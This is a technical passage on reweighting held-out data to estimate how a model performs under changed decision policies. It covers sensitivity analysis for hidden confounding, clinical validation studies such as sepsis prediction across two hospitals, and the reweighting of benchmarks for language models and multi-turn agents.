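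They applied the method to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant. The average predicted three-year risk of death, or of removal from the list because of worsening health, was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The estimated rates were 0.98 and 1.06 times the predicted ones. The models ranked patients fairly well by their risk without a transplant, with a concordance of 0.75 (the equivalent of AUROC for the time until an event), but barely better than chance by their risk after one (0.56). The weak ranking by risk after a transplant matters for deciding who should get the next liver, and an overall score would have hidden it.

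### What data can and cannot test

Held-out data can expose some violations of the assumptions, but each assumption also has a part that those data cannot test.

| Assumption | What the data can show | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Z contains the common causes | Whether weighting changes the distribution of recorded earlier variables | Whether an unrecorded variable affects both decision and outcome |
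| The other factors stay the same | Whether they varied when the policy differed in the past | Whether the new policy will change them |
| Overlap | Whether each recorded group received each decision | Whether some hidden group never did |
| Recording is the same | Sudden jumps in recorded rates | What an entry means at another hospital |
| People do not react | How people responded to earlier changes | How they will respond to something new |

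The most reliable way to satisfy the first assumption is to randomise the decision, because a coin toss has no causes in common with the outcome. Where that is impossible, outside evidence can help to check the assumption. Sperrin and colleagues used the UK records to try the method of Keogh and van Geloven on a new model of cardiovascular risk. The model looked miscalibrated in both men and women, but a few people had enormous weights, and the effective sample size was a small fraction of the actual one. When Sperrin and colleagues used the same assumptions to estimate the effects of treatment, they got effects in the wrong direction. This suggests that the weights had missed some common causes, so the apparent miscalibration may not reflect a flaw in the model.

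The first assumption can also hold for one metric and fail for another. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compared estimates from observational data with the results of an experiment on a new software feature. Careful adjustment recovered the feature's effect on general device performance, but no method recovered its effect on the kind of performance the feature targeted. An unobserved variable may have confounded only that outcome. A tester who has checked a set of weights against real data for one loss should therefore be cautious about using them for another.

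### Sensitivity analysis

If a hidden common cause may exist, the tester can ask how strong it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a version of this analysis for treatment effects that requires only a published estimate and its confidence interval.

For weighted estimates, a common choice is the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006. It puts a limit Γ on how far a hidden variable U can move the odds of a decision:

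1/Γ ≤ odds(W | Z, U) / odds(W | Z) ≤ Γ.

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, two patients with identical records may have different odds of being tested, each between half and twice what the records suggest.

For a policy of testing everyone, the usual weight of a tested patient is ŵ = 1 / P(W = 1 | Z). A probability of 1/w corresponds to odds of 1 / (w − 1), so limiting the odds also limits the correct weight w:

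1 + (ŵ − 1)/Γ ≤ w ≤ 1 + Γ(ŵ − 1).

The tester then finds the weights within these limits that maximize the loss and those that minimize it. In the severity example, ŵ is 1.37, and with Γ = 2 the correct weights lie between 1.18 and 1.74. The model misses 4.96 tested patients per 100 sick ones. Giving these missed patients the highest weight brings the misses to 8.6 per 100, and giving them the lowest brings the misses to 5.9. The other patients' weights adjust slightly to keep the total at 100.

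| Γ | Possible weights | Share of sick patients missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 6.8% |
| 2 | 1.18 to 1.74 | 5.9% to 8.6% |
| 3 | 1.12 to 2.11 | 5.6% to 10.5% |
| 9 | 1.04 to 4.33 | 5.2% to 21.5% |
| No limit | 1 or more | 5.0% to 32.0% |

The last range only reflects that the model might catch all 27 untested patients or miss them all. The range first includes the true figure of 9% at a Γ of about 2.2. Severity affects testing much more strongly than that, since the odds of a test are 24 for severe cases and 2.7 for sick patients in general, a ratio of 8.9. The range for Γ = 9 is so wide because it allows for a hidden variable that coincides exactly with the model's mistakes, while severity is only loosely related to them.

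Knowing the direction of the confounding narrows the range. If clinicians are sure that doctors favour severe cases, and that the model detects severe cases more easily, then 6.8% is a lower limit.

#### Risk scores for scarce resources

*Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the marginal sensitivity model to train risk scores instead of testing them. Its example is housing for homeless people. Caseworkers may learn about domestic violence in conversation and act on it without recording it. The people left without housing then differ from those who received it in ways the records don't show, and ordinary weighting underestimates the risk for the people caseworkers had reason to prioritize. Edmonds and colleagues choose the score that performs best under the least favourable weights Γ allows.

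They also exclude weights that contradict the data. Suppose two recorded groups are equally common, and half of each went without housing. Weights of 2.5 for unhoused people in one group and 1.5 in the other satisfy the limit for Γ = 2 and have the right average. But they would make the first group 62.5% of the population, when it is 50% in the records. Another, optional constraint is that caseworkers' private knowledge helped them, on average, identify the most vulnerable people.

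Tests of the method used 15 public datasets with known outcomes and added simulated past decisions that depended partly on those outcomes. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual risk. The columns show how much the simulated odds of going untreated differed between people with the same features but different outcomes.

| Method | No difference | 7-fold difference | 55-fold difference |
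|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighting | 0.061 | 0.146 | 0.253 |
| Doubly robust | 0.066 | 0.139 | 0.235 |
| Robust, Γ = 2.7 | 0.074 | 0.119 | 0.211 |
| Robust, Γ = 55 | 0.115 | 0.131 | 0.167 |
| All outcomes known | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

When there was hidden confounding, the robust scores were better, but still far worse than they would be with full information. When there was no hidden confounding, guarding against a large amount of it nearly doubled the error. The doubly robust method did little better than ordinary weighting because it protects against a badly fitted model but not against a missing variable.

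#### Choosing the limit

The data do not determine Γ. To get a sense of scale, an analyst can leave out a recorded variable, such as age, and see how far the odds move. If no recorded variable moves them by more than a factor of 1.5, a hidden one that moves them by a factor of 9 would have to be unusually important. A hidden variable could be that important if doctors decide mainly by how ill the patient looks. *Vector incremental treatment effects* limits the outcomes instead, by bounding the ratio between the risk people would have had under a decision they did not receive and the risk observed among those who did receive it. This may suit clinicians who know more about the disease than about how their colleagues make decisions.

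An estimate that is sensitive to hidden variables can still be right. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, the estimate that the experiment confirmed had a robustness value of only 1.31%. Roughly, a hidden variable that explained 1.31% of the remaining variation in both feature use and the outcome could have accounted for the whole effect, under one assumption about how closely the two influences align. Apparently, no such variable was present for that outcome.

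## How well simulated shifts have matched real ones

Checking a simulated testing policy requires labelled records from a place where doctors actually followed a different policy. Few of the studies described so far had such records.

### A sepsis model at two hospitals

Subbaswamy and colleagues had data from two hospitals in the same health network. The data from Hospital A covered 278,947 emergency department encounters over four years, 2.1% of them with sepsis. They held out 10,000 patients and used the rest to train a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The model diagnosed sepsis from vital signs, age, gender, two blood tests (lactate and white cell count) and whether doctors had ordered those tests.

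At Hospital B, which supplied 96,574 encounters, doctors measured lactate in 23% of patients, compared with 11% at Hospital A. The hospitals were otherwise similar, with nearly the same age distributions, similar shares of women (39% at B and 42% at A) and similar rates of missing white cell counts (28% and 27%). The largest recorded difference was therefore in lactate testing, which was the shift Subbaswamy and colleagues wanted to simulate.

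In one study, researchers held disease status and demographics fixed, let test orders shift, and estimated the model's accuracy on the worst fraction of Hospital A's held-out patients, for many different fractions. Smaller fractions had higher testing rates. At a fraction of 0.39, the testing rate reached 23%, the same as at Hospital B, so the researchers expected accuracy at B to be at least as high as the estimate for that fraction. Accuracy at B was lower than at A, roughly equal to the estimate, and well inside the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

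This is encouraging, because they chose the fraction using nothing from Hospital B except its testing rate. But the estimate is a lower limit on accuracy over a set of policies, and accuracy at a real hospital should normally be higher, since its doctors don't order tests to defeat the model. A result right at the limit could mean that Hospital B's policy is nearly the worst in the set, that the estimated limit is too high, or that something other than testing also lowered accuracy.

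The higher sepsis rate at B, 2.8% compared with 2.1% at A, may have contributed to the difference in accuracy. A classifier that never diagnosed sepsis would be 97.9% accurate at A and 97.2% accurate at B, regardless of how doctors ordered tests. The simulation kept the sepsis rate at 2.1%, so it doesn't include this effect.

Hospital B's policy may also fall outside the set even if the overall testing rates match. A fraction of 0.39 covers only policies whose weights never exceed 1 / 0.39 = 2.56. If doctors tested 5% of healthy young adults at A and 15% at B, those tests would have a weight of 3, and accuracy at B could fall below the limit without any error in the method.

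A more direct test using the same data would be to estimate B's ordering policy given disease status and demographics, reweight A's records to that policy, and compare the weighted accuracy with the actual accuracy at B. This forecast could be too high or too low, whereas the worst-case estimate would have counted as a success at any accuracy above the limit. The worst-case estimate was also tested on only one model and one pair of similar hospitals.

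### Comparing models on their worst subsets

Subbaswamy and colleagues used the same method to compare two random forests trained on the same records. For the second, they weighted each training record by 1 / P(order | disease, demographics), which makes test orders roughly independent of sepsis. They then evaluated each model on its own worst subsets. The second model's advantage grew as the subsets shrank, but it was statistically significant only at fractions of 0.1 and below, which represent extreme changes in test ordering. A fraction of 0.1 allows weights of up to 10 and leaves about 1,000 patients, of whom about 21 have sepsis.

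They also compared the first model with qSOFA, a simple bedside score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA at every fraction, even on the subsets that were worst for the model. Using those subsets favours qSOFA, which makes the comparison demanding. But accuracy is a less demanding measure, because sepsis is so rare here that accuracy depends mostly on false alarms. A score that caught every septic patient but also flagged 10% of the others would be 90% accurate, while never diagnosing sepsis would be 97.9% accurate.

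In the smaller subsets, test orders were less correlated with sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model would perform worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, but that doubling the testing rate would harm it only slightly. The result at Hospital B is consistent with the claim about doubling the rate. Only simulations support the claim about wide testing and both model comparisons.

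### Matching one clinical population to another

Hospitals often cannot share patient records but can publish summary tables. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, proposed using these tables to reweight internal data. The tester looks for weights that make the internal averages match the published averages of the external population, then computes the model's score with those weights.

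In *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023) compared such estimates with actual scores, using five US databases of 205,789 to 3.3 million patients taking medication for major depression. Their logistic regressions predicted whether a patient would have a first fracture, seizure, gastrointestinal bleed, or episode of diarrhoea or insomnia within a year. One version used only age and sex, and the other added 84 features from the patient's medical history. They trained each model on one database and tested it on the others. This gave an internal score, an actual external score and an estimate of the external score.

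For most of the larger models, the estimated AUROC was closer to the actual external AUROC than the internal AUROC was, but for the age-and-sex models it was sometimes further away. Some populations were also too different to match. Only 0.7% of patients in one commercial insurance database were 65 or older, compared with 97.2% in a Medicare database. The software checks for overlap before it weights the records, and then checks that no weighted average differs from its target by more than 0.1 standard deviations. For some pairs of databases, the larger model failed these checks and got no estimate, while the age-and-sex model passed but got a poor one. El-Hay and colleagues suspect that these populations differed greatly in ways that age and sex did not capture. The checks can therefore miss important differences between populations when a model has few features.

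The estimates of the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, were very accurate for both kinds of model. This accuracy may be easy to achieve when an outcome is rare, because the Brier score is then usually close to the outcome's frequency, and an estimate that gets the frequency right will get most of the Brier score right too. Seizures, for instance, occurred in 0.4% of patients in the commercial database and 1.0% in the Medicaid one.

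This method uses published statistics reported separately for patients with and without the outcome, so its weights can capture some changes in how features relate to outcomes, unlike weights based on features alone. But it requires outcomes already recorded at the external site, so it can estimate performance in a known population but not under a policy that nobody has adopted.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, ran the weighting in the opposite direction. They studied 10,693 patients who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. They trained logistic regressions on four hospitals at a time to predict death within 30 days, and tested each on the fifth. Then they weighted the fifth hospital's patients to resemble those of the other four. If the hospitals differ only in their mix of patients,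 the weighted score should match the internal one.

Four of the five hospitals showed a gap between the internal and external Brier scores. Weighting shrank or removed the gap at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, so the mix of patients seems to account for most of it there. A larger gap remained at Hospital 5, which differed from the others in at least one respect, since surgeons there reached the heart through the femoral artery in 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere. Each hospital had only about 45 to 80 deaths, so small differences between scores could easily be due to chance.

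Azizmalayeri and colleagues also used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and tries to reconstruct it, to measure how unfamiliar each patient was. A large reconstruction error means the record is unlike those the network was trained on. At Hospital 4, the model's error rose gradually with unfamiliarity and then jumped for the least familiar tenth of patients. An average over all patients would hide this jump, which matters for simulation because a new policy may make such patients much more common.

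Weights can also transfer information about outcomes. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) trained prognostic models for patients who had surgery and chemotherapy, using weights based on a meta-analysis to correct for differences in outcomes given features. For four of the five training cohorts, the weights improved average calibration in the other cohorts. They helped most where the unweighted model was worst calibrated. Because these weights changed the model, the result doesn't show that they could have predicted its error.

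### How much the features explain

To see what feature weights can achieve, it helps to split the change in a model's loss into two parts. Let μ(X) be the expected loss given the features in the source distribution P, and let Q be the target distribution. Then

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = {E_Q[μ(X)] − E_P[μ(X)]} + E_Q[ℓ − μ(X)].

The first part comes from the change in features, and feature weights estimate it when there is overlap. The second comes from the change in outcomes given features, and using feature weights means assuming that this part is zero.

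In the artificial hospital, the features are the test order and the result. The table shows what a tester would predict for three changes in testing, using either perfect weights on these features or the policy weights Q(O | Y) / P(O | Y).

| New testing policy | Actual error | Predicted by feature weights | Predicted by policy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds + 1 | 26.2% | 25.2% | 26.2% |
| Half of each group tested | 44.0% | 26.4% | 44.0% |
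| Testing rates swapped | 62.7% | 27.5% | 62.7% |

The error in the source is 25.2%, so when doctors order tests by coin toss, the change in features explains about 6% of the rise in error. The rest comes from the change in the relationship between test orders and illness. Policy weights capture this change because the policy depends on the label. Evidence that feature weights explain little of a real shift is therefore a problem for anyone estimating performance from unlabelled records. For a tester simulating a policy, it is a warning that real settings differ in more than the features, and perhaps in more than the policy.

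Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments, covering 25 hypotheses. They mostly estimated treatment effects, but the statistical problem is the same as for a model's loss. For each pair of sites that had tested the same hypothesis, they predicted the result at the second site using the full data from the first and only the participants' characteristics from the second, such as age, gender, education and political views. They then checked whether the actual result fell inside a 95% prediction interval.

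Although the laboratories were trying to run identical experiments, intervals that assumed no shift contained the actual result less than 95% of the time. Adjusting for the participants' characteristics, whether by weighting alone or with a doubly robust estimate, did not fix this. Coverage was sometimes lower than without adjustment, because the adjusted intervals were too narrow for the remaining uncertainty. The adjustment also did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the actual results.

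Jin and colleagues cite a similar, earlier result from *Is It Who You Are or Where You Are?* (Lu, Ben-Michael, Feller and Miratrix, 2023). In experiments on welfare-to-work programmes, differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. *Diagnosing model performance under distribution shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) studied prediction models directly and split drops in performance into those due to changes in features and those due to changes in outcomes given features. According to Jin and colleagues, these studies found that the observed features often explain only a small part of a real shift. Kern and colleagues (2016), who also studied many sites, found that adjusted estimates were unbiased on average across sites, though errors at individual sites could still be large if they cancelled out.

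#### Predicting the size of the unexplained part

Jin and colleagues found a more hopeful pattern when they measured both kinds of shift in standard deviations. The unexplained shift was usually smaller than the shift in the participants' characteristics. They therefore propose the interval

weighted estimate ± t · s,

where s is the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the features don't explain, and t is the typical difference between the sites' feature averages:

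t = √[(1/L) Σ (difference in average of feature j)² / (variance of feature j)],

with the sum over all L features. These intervals contained the actual result about 95% of the time for most hypotheses. They were also much narrower than intervals based on the worst shift within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence.

One proposed explanation is that many small chance events make each small part of the population somewhat more or less common at one site than at another. Because these events favour no particular direction, they shift recorded and unrecorded characteristics by similar amounts, so the size of the shift can be estimated from the recorded ones.

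If the rule held for a model's error rate, a tester could use it to widen an interval. Suppose feature averages differ by about 0.1 standard deviations and the model errs on a quarter of records. The standard deviation of the 0-or-1 loss is then about 0.43, so the margin is about 4 percentage points.

But Jin and colleagues limit the rule to settings where people try to keep conditions the same, and a new testing policy is a deliberate change. In the artificial hospital, the coin toss doesn't change the total number of tests, so the features barely change. It gives t ≈ 0.10 and s ≈ 0.42, so the interval around the feature-weighted estimate runs from 22% to 31%, but the actual error is 44%.

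### A shift that weights could repair, and one they could not

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the two kinds of shift in *Available Guardrails*, using classifiers that sort users' requests by intent and answer only when they seem confident enough. Precision is the share of answers that are correct, and coverage is the share of requests the classifier answers. The target precision was 90%. They created the shifts themselves, using five trained models and 30 repetitions for each.

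In the first shift, the share of requests that matched none of the classifier's intents was raised to 30%. The old confidence threshold then gave a precision of only 75.3%. New thresholds were chosen on calibration data reweighted in one of two ways.

| Method | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights, from the known change in label frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Weights estimated by a classifier that tells old requests from new | 86.7% | 68.7% |

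The exact weights restored the required precision, but the classifier then left more than half of the requests unanswered. The estimated weights did not reach the required precision. A real deployment would usually have only estimated weights, so the first row shows what is possible in principle.

In the second shift, Priye and colleagues turned some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors and left the requests unchanged. The features kept the same distribution, so every feature weight was 1 and the weights contained no information about the problem. When 5% of the confident correct answers became errors, new labels restored precision to 91.3% at a coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, no threshold passed the test, so the classifier answered nothing.

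Monitoring was slow to detect this kind of change. When 2.5% of the confident correct answers became errors, a monitor that labelled some of the traffic detected the change within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of cases.

### What a convincing test would require

The best opportunity to compare a simulated shift with a real one is a change of policy with a known date. Suppose a hospital adds lactate to the standard blood tests for every feverish patient from 1 March. Its patients, laboratory and record-keeping will probably be much the same in April as in February, which is not true of two different hospitals. Similar hospitals that didn't change their policy would show whether the model's error was drifting anyway. Randomising the order in which hospitals adopt the policy would be better still, so that early adopters don't differ systematically from late ones.

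The tester should choose the model, the weights, the metric and the interval before anyone sees outcomes from the new period. Otherwise it is too easy to adjust Z or the clipping limit until the simulated result matches the real one. The tester should also list the other expected differences between the two periods. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* recommends describing such differences between the tested and intended settings, but does not yet offer a method for measuring how serious they are.

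A tester can learn more by making two predictions, one using the new policy as written in the guideline and one using the policy doctors actually followed, estimated later from the new records. If only the second is right, the reweighting worked but the tester misjudged how doctors would respond to the guideline. If both are wrong, something else changed, or Z was missing a common cause. The tester should also compare both predictions with the simplest forecast, which is that the error will stay the same.

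The change also has to be large enough to measure. Raising the log-odds of a test by 1 in the artificial hospital raises the error rate by only one percentage point. With 1,000 records in each period, the difference between the predicted and observed error has a standard error of about 2 points, which is too large to distinguish a correct prediction from a forecast of no change. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of a point would take about 70,000 records in each period. The coin toss raises the error by almost 19 points, so 1,000 records would be plenty.

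A single success proves little, even with ample data. If a method's 95% intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time, it will still pass a test at one site seven times out of ten. Across 20 independent sites, it would have less than a 1% chance of passing at 19 or more. Hospitals that share a guideline or an owner provide less independent evidence, because the same mistake may affect them all. The comparison of generated and real scanner images by Stammel and colleagues is closer to this standard than the sepsis study, because it covered 18 chest X-ray classifiers and included both gains and losses.

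The sites should include some where the policy became less selective and some where doctors simply ordered more tests. In the artificial hospital, weighting on features fails most badly when the policy becomes less selective.

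## Reweighting evaluations of language models and agents

Developers usually test a language model on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a way of grading the responses. Whoever assembles the benchmark chooses its mix of prompts, and users send a different mix. The tester can correct for this with the same weights as before. If W is the kind of prompt, such as its task, language or type of user, each prompt gets the weight Q(W) / P(W), which is that kind's share of prompts in deployment divided by its share in the benchmark.

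A conditional policy also has a close counterpart. Z can be the task, and W can be a feature that appears more often with some tasks than with others, such as web browser access or a system prompt (standing instructions that a company puts before the user's messages).

Reweighting is in one respect easier for language models than for hospitals, because the same model has the same distribution of responses to a given full input wherever it runs. But testers never weight on the full input. They weight on a label or a numerical summary, so they have to assume that prompts with the same label or summary are alike in both settings.

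### The same failure rates under two mixes

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of four kinds of prompt, and a tester wants to choose between two models for a consumer chat service or a coding assistant. The numbers here are invented.

| Kind of prompt | Model A fails | Model B fails | Share of benchmark | Share of consumer chat | Share of coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 2% | 4% | 25% | 70% | 5% |
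| Writing and editing | 4% | 6% | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Programming | 10% | 6% | 25% | 8% | 80% |
| Data analysis | 20% | 12% | 25% | 2% | 10% |
| **Model A overall** | | | 9.0% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| **Model B overall** | | | 7.0% | 4.7% | 6.5% |

Model B does better on the benchmark and in the coding assistant, but Model A does better in consumer chat. A programming prompt has a weight of 0.80 / 0.25 = 3.2 in the coding mix and 0.32 in the chat mix. With 1,000 prompts, the coding mix has an effective sample size of 382.

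These figures assume that programming prompts in the benchmark are like those in the coding assistant. Suppose 20% of the benchmark's programming prompts come with a system prompt, and Model A fails on 6% of those and 11% of the others, which averages to 10%. In the coding assistant, 90% of programming prompts have a system prompt. Within programming, prompts with a system prompt therefore get a weight of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and the others get 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. Model A's failure rate on programming falls from 10% to 6.5%, and its overall rate in the coding assistant falls from 10.3% to 7.5%.

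That correction could also be wrong if the benchmark mostly has system prompts on easy tasks. Unlike doctors, the tester can add the system prompt to every programming prompt and run the model again. This removes the confounding, but someone has to grade the new responses, and it can't show how users would phrase their requests in a product with that system prompt.

### Scores for a few standard mixes

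*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) proposes that evaluators publish weighted scores for a few standard environments, such as consumer chat, office work and coding assistance. Usage logs would supply each category's share of usage in an environment, and the environment's score would be the sum of the category scores times those shares, as in the table above. Where errors are much more serious in some categories than in others, Gans suggests also weighting by severity.

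The argument for reweighting comes from an economic model in which an AI system is reliable near things it knows and unreliable in the gaps between them. Gans compares it to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long one, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A benchmark that weights every region of tasks equally is like the 5-metre average. If gaps occur at random in Gans's model, the error that users experience is twice the error on such a benchmark.

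The direction of that bias depends on users spending more of their time where the model is weak. That may not hold, because developers also put effort into common requests. In the invented example above, the equal-weight benchmark makes both models look worse than they are in consumer chat. When no usage data exist, Gans recommends reporting how much a model's error varies between categories. A large spread is a reason to worry about the mix, but it doesn't show which way the score would move.

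Evaluators outside the AI companies rarely have usage logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share. OpenAI cautions that people probably shared few of their more sensitive conversations, and that the uses of AI have changed a lot in the past few years. Weights can correct the proportion of medical questions, for example, but the medical questions that people were willing to share may still differ from the rest.

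### Few graded answers and many cheap scores

Expert grading is expensive, so a weighted score may rest on few answers. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combine a small graded sample with signals that are cheap enough to collect for every prompt, such as scores from another language model acting as a judge. They weight each prompt by Q(Z) / P(Z), where Z is its profile, meaning recorded facts such as its subject or difficulty. With a single cheap signal, their deployment-weighted score is

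Ȳ_graded − β · (S̄_graded − S̄_all),

where Ȳ is the weighted share of correct answers and S̄ is the weighted average of the cheap signal, first over the graded prompts and then over all of them.

Suppose experts grade 100 of 1,000 responses and the weighted accuracy is 80%. The judge's average score is 0.78 on the graded responses and 0.74 on all of them, so the graded sample was apparently slightly easier than the full set. If β is 0.9, the estimate is 80 − 0.9 × (78 − 74) = 76.4%. If the judge scores every response too high by the same amount, both averages rise equally and the estimate doesn't change. The method sets β from the graded responses to reduce noise, and β shrinks towards zero if the judge's scores are only weakly correlated with correctness.

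The judge's scores only make the estimate more precise. The estimate still assumes that, within a profile, correctness and the judge's scores have the same distribution in deployment as in the benchmark. If deployed algebra questions are longer and messier than the benchmark's, more judging won't correct the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues tested a related estimator of accuracy within each profile on eight benchmarks, with three models and three sizes of graded sample. Its relative efficiency ranged from 2.73 to 11.03, so a plain average would need roughly 3 to 11 times as many graded answers for the same precision. They derived the deployment-weighted version but did not test it.

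### Weights over prompt embeddings

Some prompts have no useful labels. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, predict a model's score on a new programming benchmark from its results on an old one, using only the text of the new prompts. They use the language model BERT to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Similar texts usually have similar embeddings. They fit one density model to the embeddings of the old prompts and another to those of the new prompts. An old prompt's weight is its density under the model fitted to the new prompts divided by its density under the model fitted to the old ones. They cap the weights at their 90th percentile and normalise them.

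They used two sets of prompts, one of 1,140 and one of 992, and predicted scores on each from results on the other. The models were four versions of CodeLlama, from 2023. The average error was 1.1 percentage points for CodeBLEU, which measures how closely generated code resembles a reference solution. For the share of programs that pass their tests, which matters more, they tried only the smallest model, and the errors were 2.2 and 2.1 points.

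The two benchmarks were very similar in difficulty, so even assuming no change between them would have given small errors. Linear regression, one of the baselines, had CodeBLEU errors of −0.5, −2.2, −3.4 and +0.9 points for the four models in one direction and the same errors with opposite signs in the other, as would happen if it simply predicted that the new average would equal the old one. The average size of these errors is 1.7 points, so the weights apparently reduced the average error by about 0.6 points compared with assuming no change. Shi and colleagues also chose the 90th percentile after trying five caps on these same benchmarks, and the other four gave average errors between 2.2 and 2.8 points. With only 100 prompts from each benchmark, one error reached 17 points.

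The method assumes that prompts with the same embedding would get the same average score in both benchmarks. This can fail because of the prompts or because of the grading:

- Two prompts can lie close together although one contains a detail that makes it much harder. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that any numerical representation of text leaves some variables out, and derives bounds on performance from how strong the omitted variables might be.
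- Shi and colleagues' proof holds the grading fixed, but a new benchmark comes with its own tests and reference solutions. Stricter tests would lower the score without changing a word of any prompt.

Overlap is also doubtful if the new benchmark uses another programming language, a case Shi and colleagues did not try. We can't tell from a bad prediction alone which assumption failed, since the density models may have fitted badly. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models used as judges, therefore treats unchanged labels and overlap as separate hypotheses, and does not infer that the labels have changed just because one weighting method fails.

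### Ratios multiply over a conversation

So far each record has been one prompt and one response. An agent, a model that acts over many steps, influences its later inputs. If it asks a clarifying question, the user answers it, and if it gives bad advice, the user may complain or leave.

If a new agent replaces the old one, the weight of a logged conversation is a product of ratios, as for any repeated decision, with one ratio for each of the agent's replies:

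w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | history) / π_old(aₜ | history),

where aₜ is the agent's reply at turn t and π is the agent's policy. Suppose the old agent asks a question in 20% of turns and the new one in 40%, whatever came before. Over one turn, the average squared weight is 0.4² / 0.2 + 0.6² / 0.8 = 1.25, which is harmless. Over ten turns it is 1.25¹⁰ = 9.3, so 1,000 conversations have an effective sample size of about 107.

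The problem is far worse for real agents, because a reply may be hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and each token has its own ratio. Two different models will almost never assign similar probabilities to the same paragraph. The tester can classify replies only as questions or answers, but then has to assume that users react to all questions in the same way.

#### Simulated users

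Many testers instead have a language model play the user. To simulate particular kinds of user, they commonly label each logged conversation after it ends, for instance as successful, and train the simulator to write messages that fit the label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a label carries information about the agent in the logged conversation, so the simulator becomes inaccurate when it talks to a new agent.

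In the paper's two-step example, users open with request A or B equally often, the agent responds, and the conversation succeeds or fails. The tester asks the simulator for successful conversations. The new agent is stricter than the old one and succeeds less often with both requests.

| Opening request | Succeeds with old agent | Share of old agent's successes | Succeeds with new agent | Share of new agent's successes | Ratio of shares |
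|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 66.7% | 50% | 83.3% | 1.25 |
| B | 50% | 33.3% | 10% | 16.7% | 0.5 |

The simulator learned from the old agent's successes, so it opens with A two thirds of the time. Among the new agent's successes, five sixths should open with A. The simulator imitates its training data perfectly, so this error comes entirely from the change of agent. The last column gives the weights that would correct it. They average 1, and their variance is ⅔ × 0.25² + ⅓ × 0.5² = 0.125.

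Each later turn needs its own ratio. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if every turn's ratio has a variance of at least η, the product of the ratios over T turns has a variance of at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1. If every turn's ratio had the same variance as the first turn's in the example, 1,000 simulated conversations would have an effective sample size of at most about 308 after ten turns and 95 after twenty.

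Leaving the weights out causes bias instead. In another of their examples, an agent recommends one of two products. One sells 80% of the time and the other 20%. The old agent recommended them equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a sale. A new agent that always recommends the better product would sell 80% of the time with real users. But the new agent's success rate stays at 50% with a simulator whose outcome labels follow the old agent's record.

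They also trained simulators on real conversations about buying shoes and ran them with four agents that were not in the training data. As a rough proxy for the instability of the ratios, they compared the variance in how much simulated and real users wrote. The standard simulator's variance was 1.76 times that of real users in two-turn conversations and 7.19 times in conversations with six or more turns. For a simulator that tracked the user's current state and knew the agent's instructions, the variance stayed between 0.99 and 1.07 times that of real users.

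Evaluations should specify what users are like before the conversation and let the conversation determine the outcome. When Tennenholtz and colleagues asked for users who end up frustrated, 75% to 78% became frustrated, whichever agent they talked to. When they asked for impatient users, 39% became frustrated with a long-winded agent and 10% with a sympathetic one.

### Replaying real conversations

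Another way to avoid multiplying ratios is to change only one reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study by OpenAI, takes a real conversation from a recent deployment, keeps everything up to a certain point, and has a new model write the next reply. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers made their predictions for one model, GPT-5.4, without seeing the outcomes. The study reports that, for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts.

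Replaying needs no weights as long as next month's users resemble last month's. If the company expects a new product to attract more programmers, it can give programmers' conversations more weight. But the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so the results don't show where a conversation would go after several turns with the new model. The study also left out conversations with file attachments, and reweighting the others can't replace them.

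### Failures that the test set does not contain

If a model never fails on the test set, its weighted failure rate is zero under every mix of prompts, and so is the usual standard error. But a model that passes all 10,000 test prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 0.03% on prompts of that kind, at the upper end of a 95% interval. If no weight in the new mix exceeds 5, the failure rate there can be at most five times as high, or 0.15%. For a service that handles 100 million prompts a day, that would allow 150,000 failures a day. If the new mix also includes a kind of prompt that the benchmark lacks, such as long sessions with access to a company's files, the weights give no upper limit on the failure rate.

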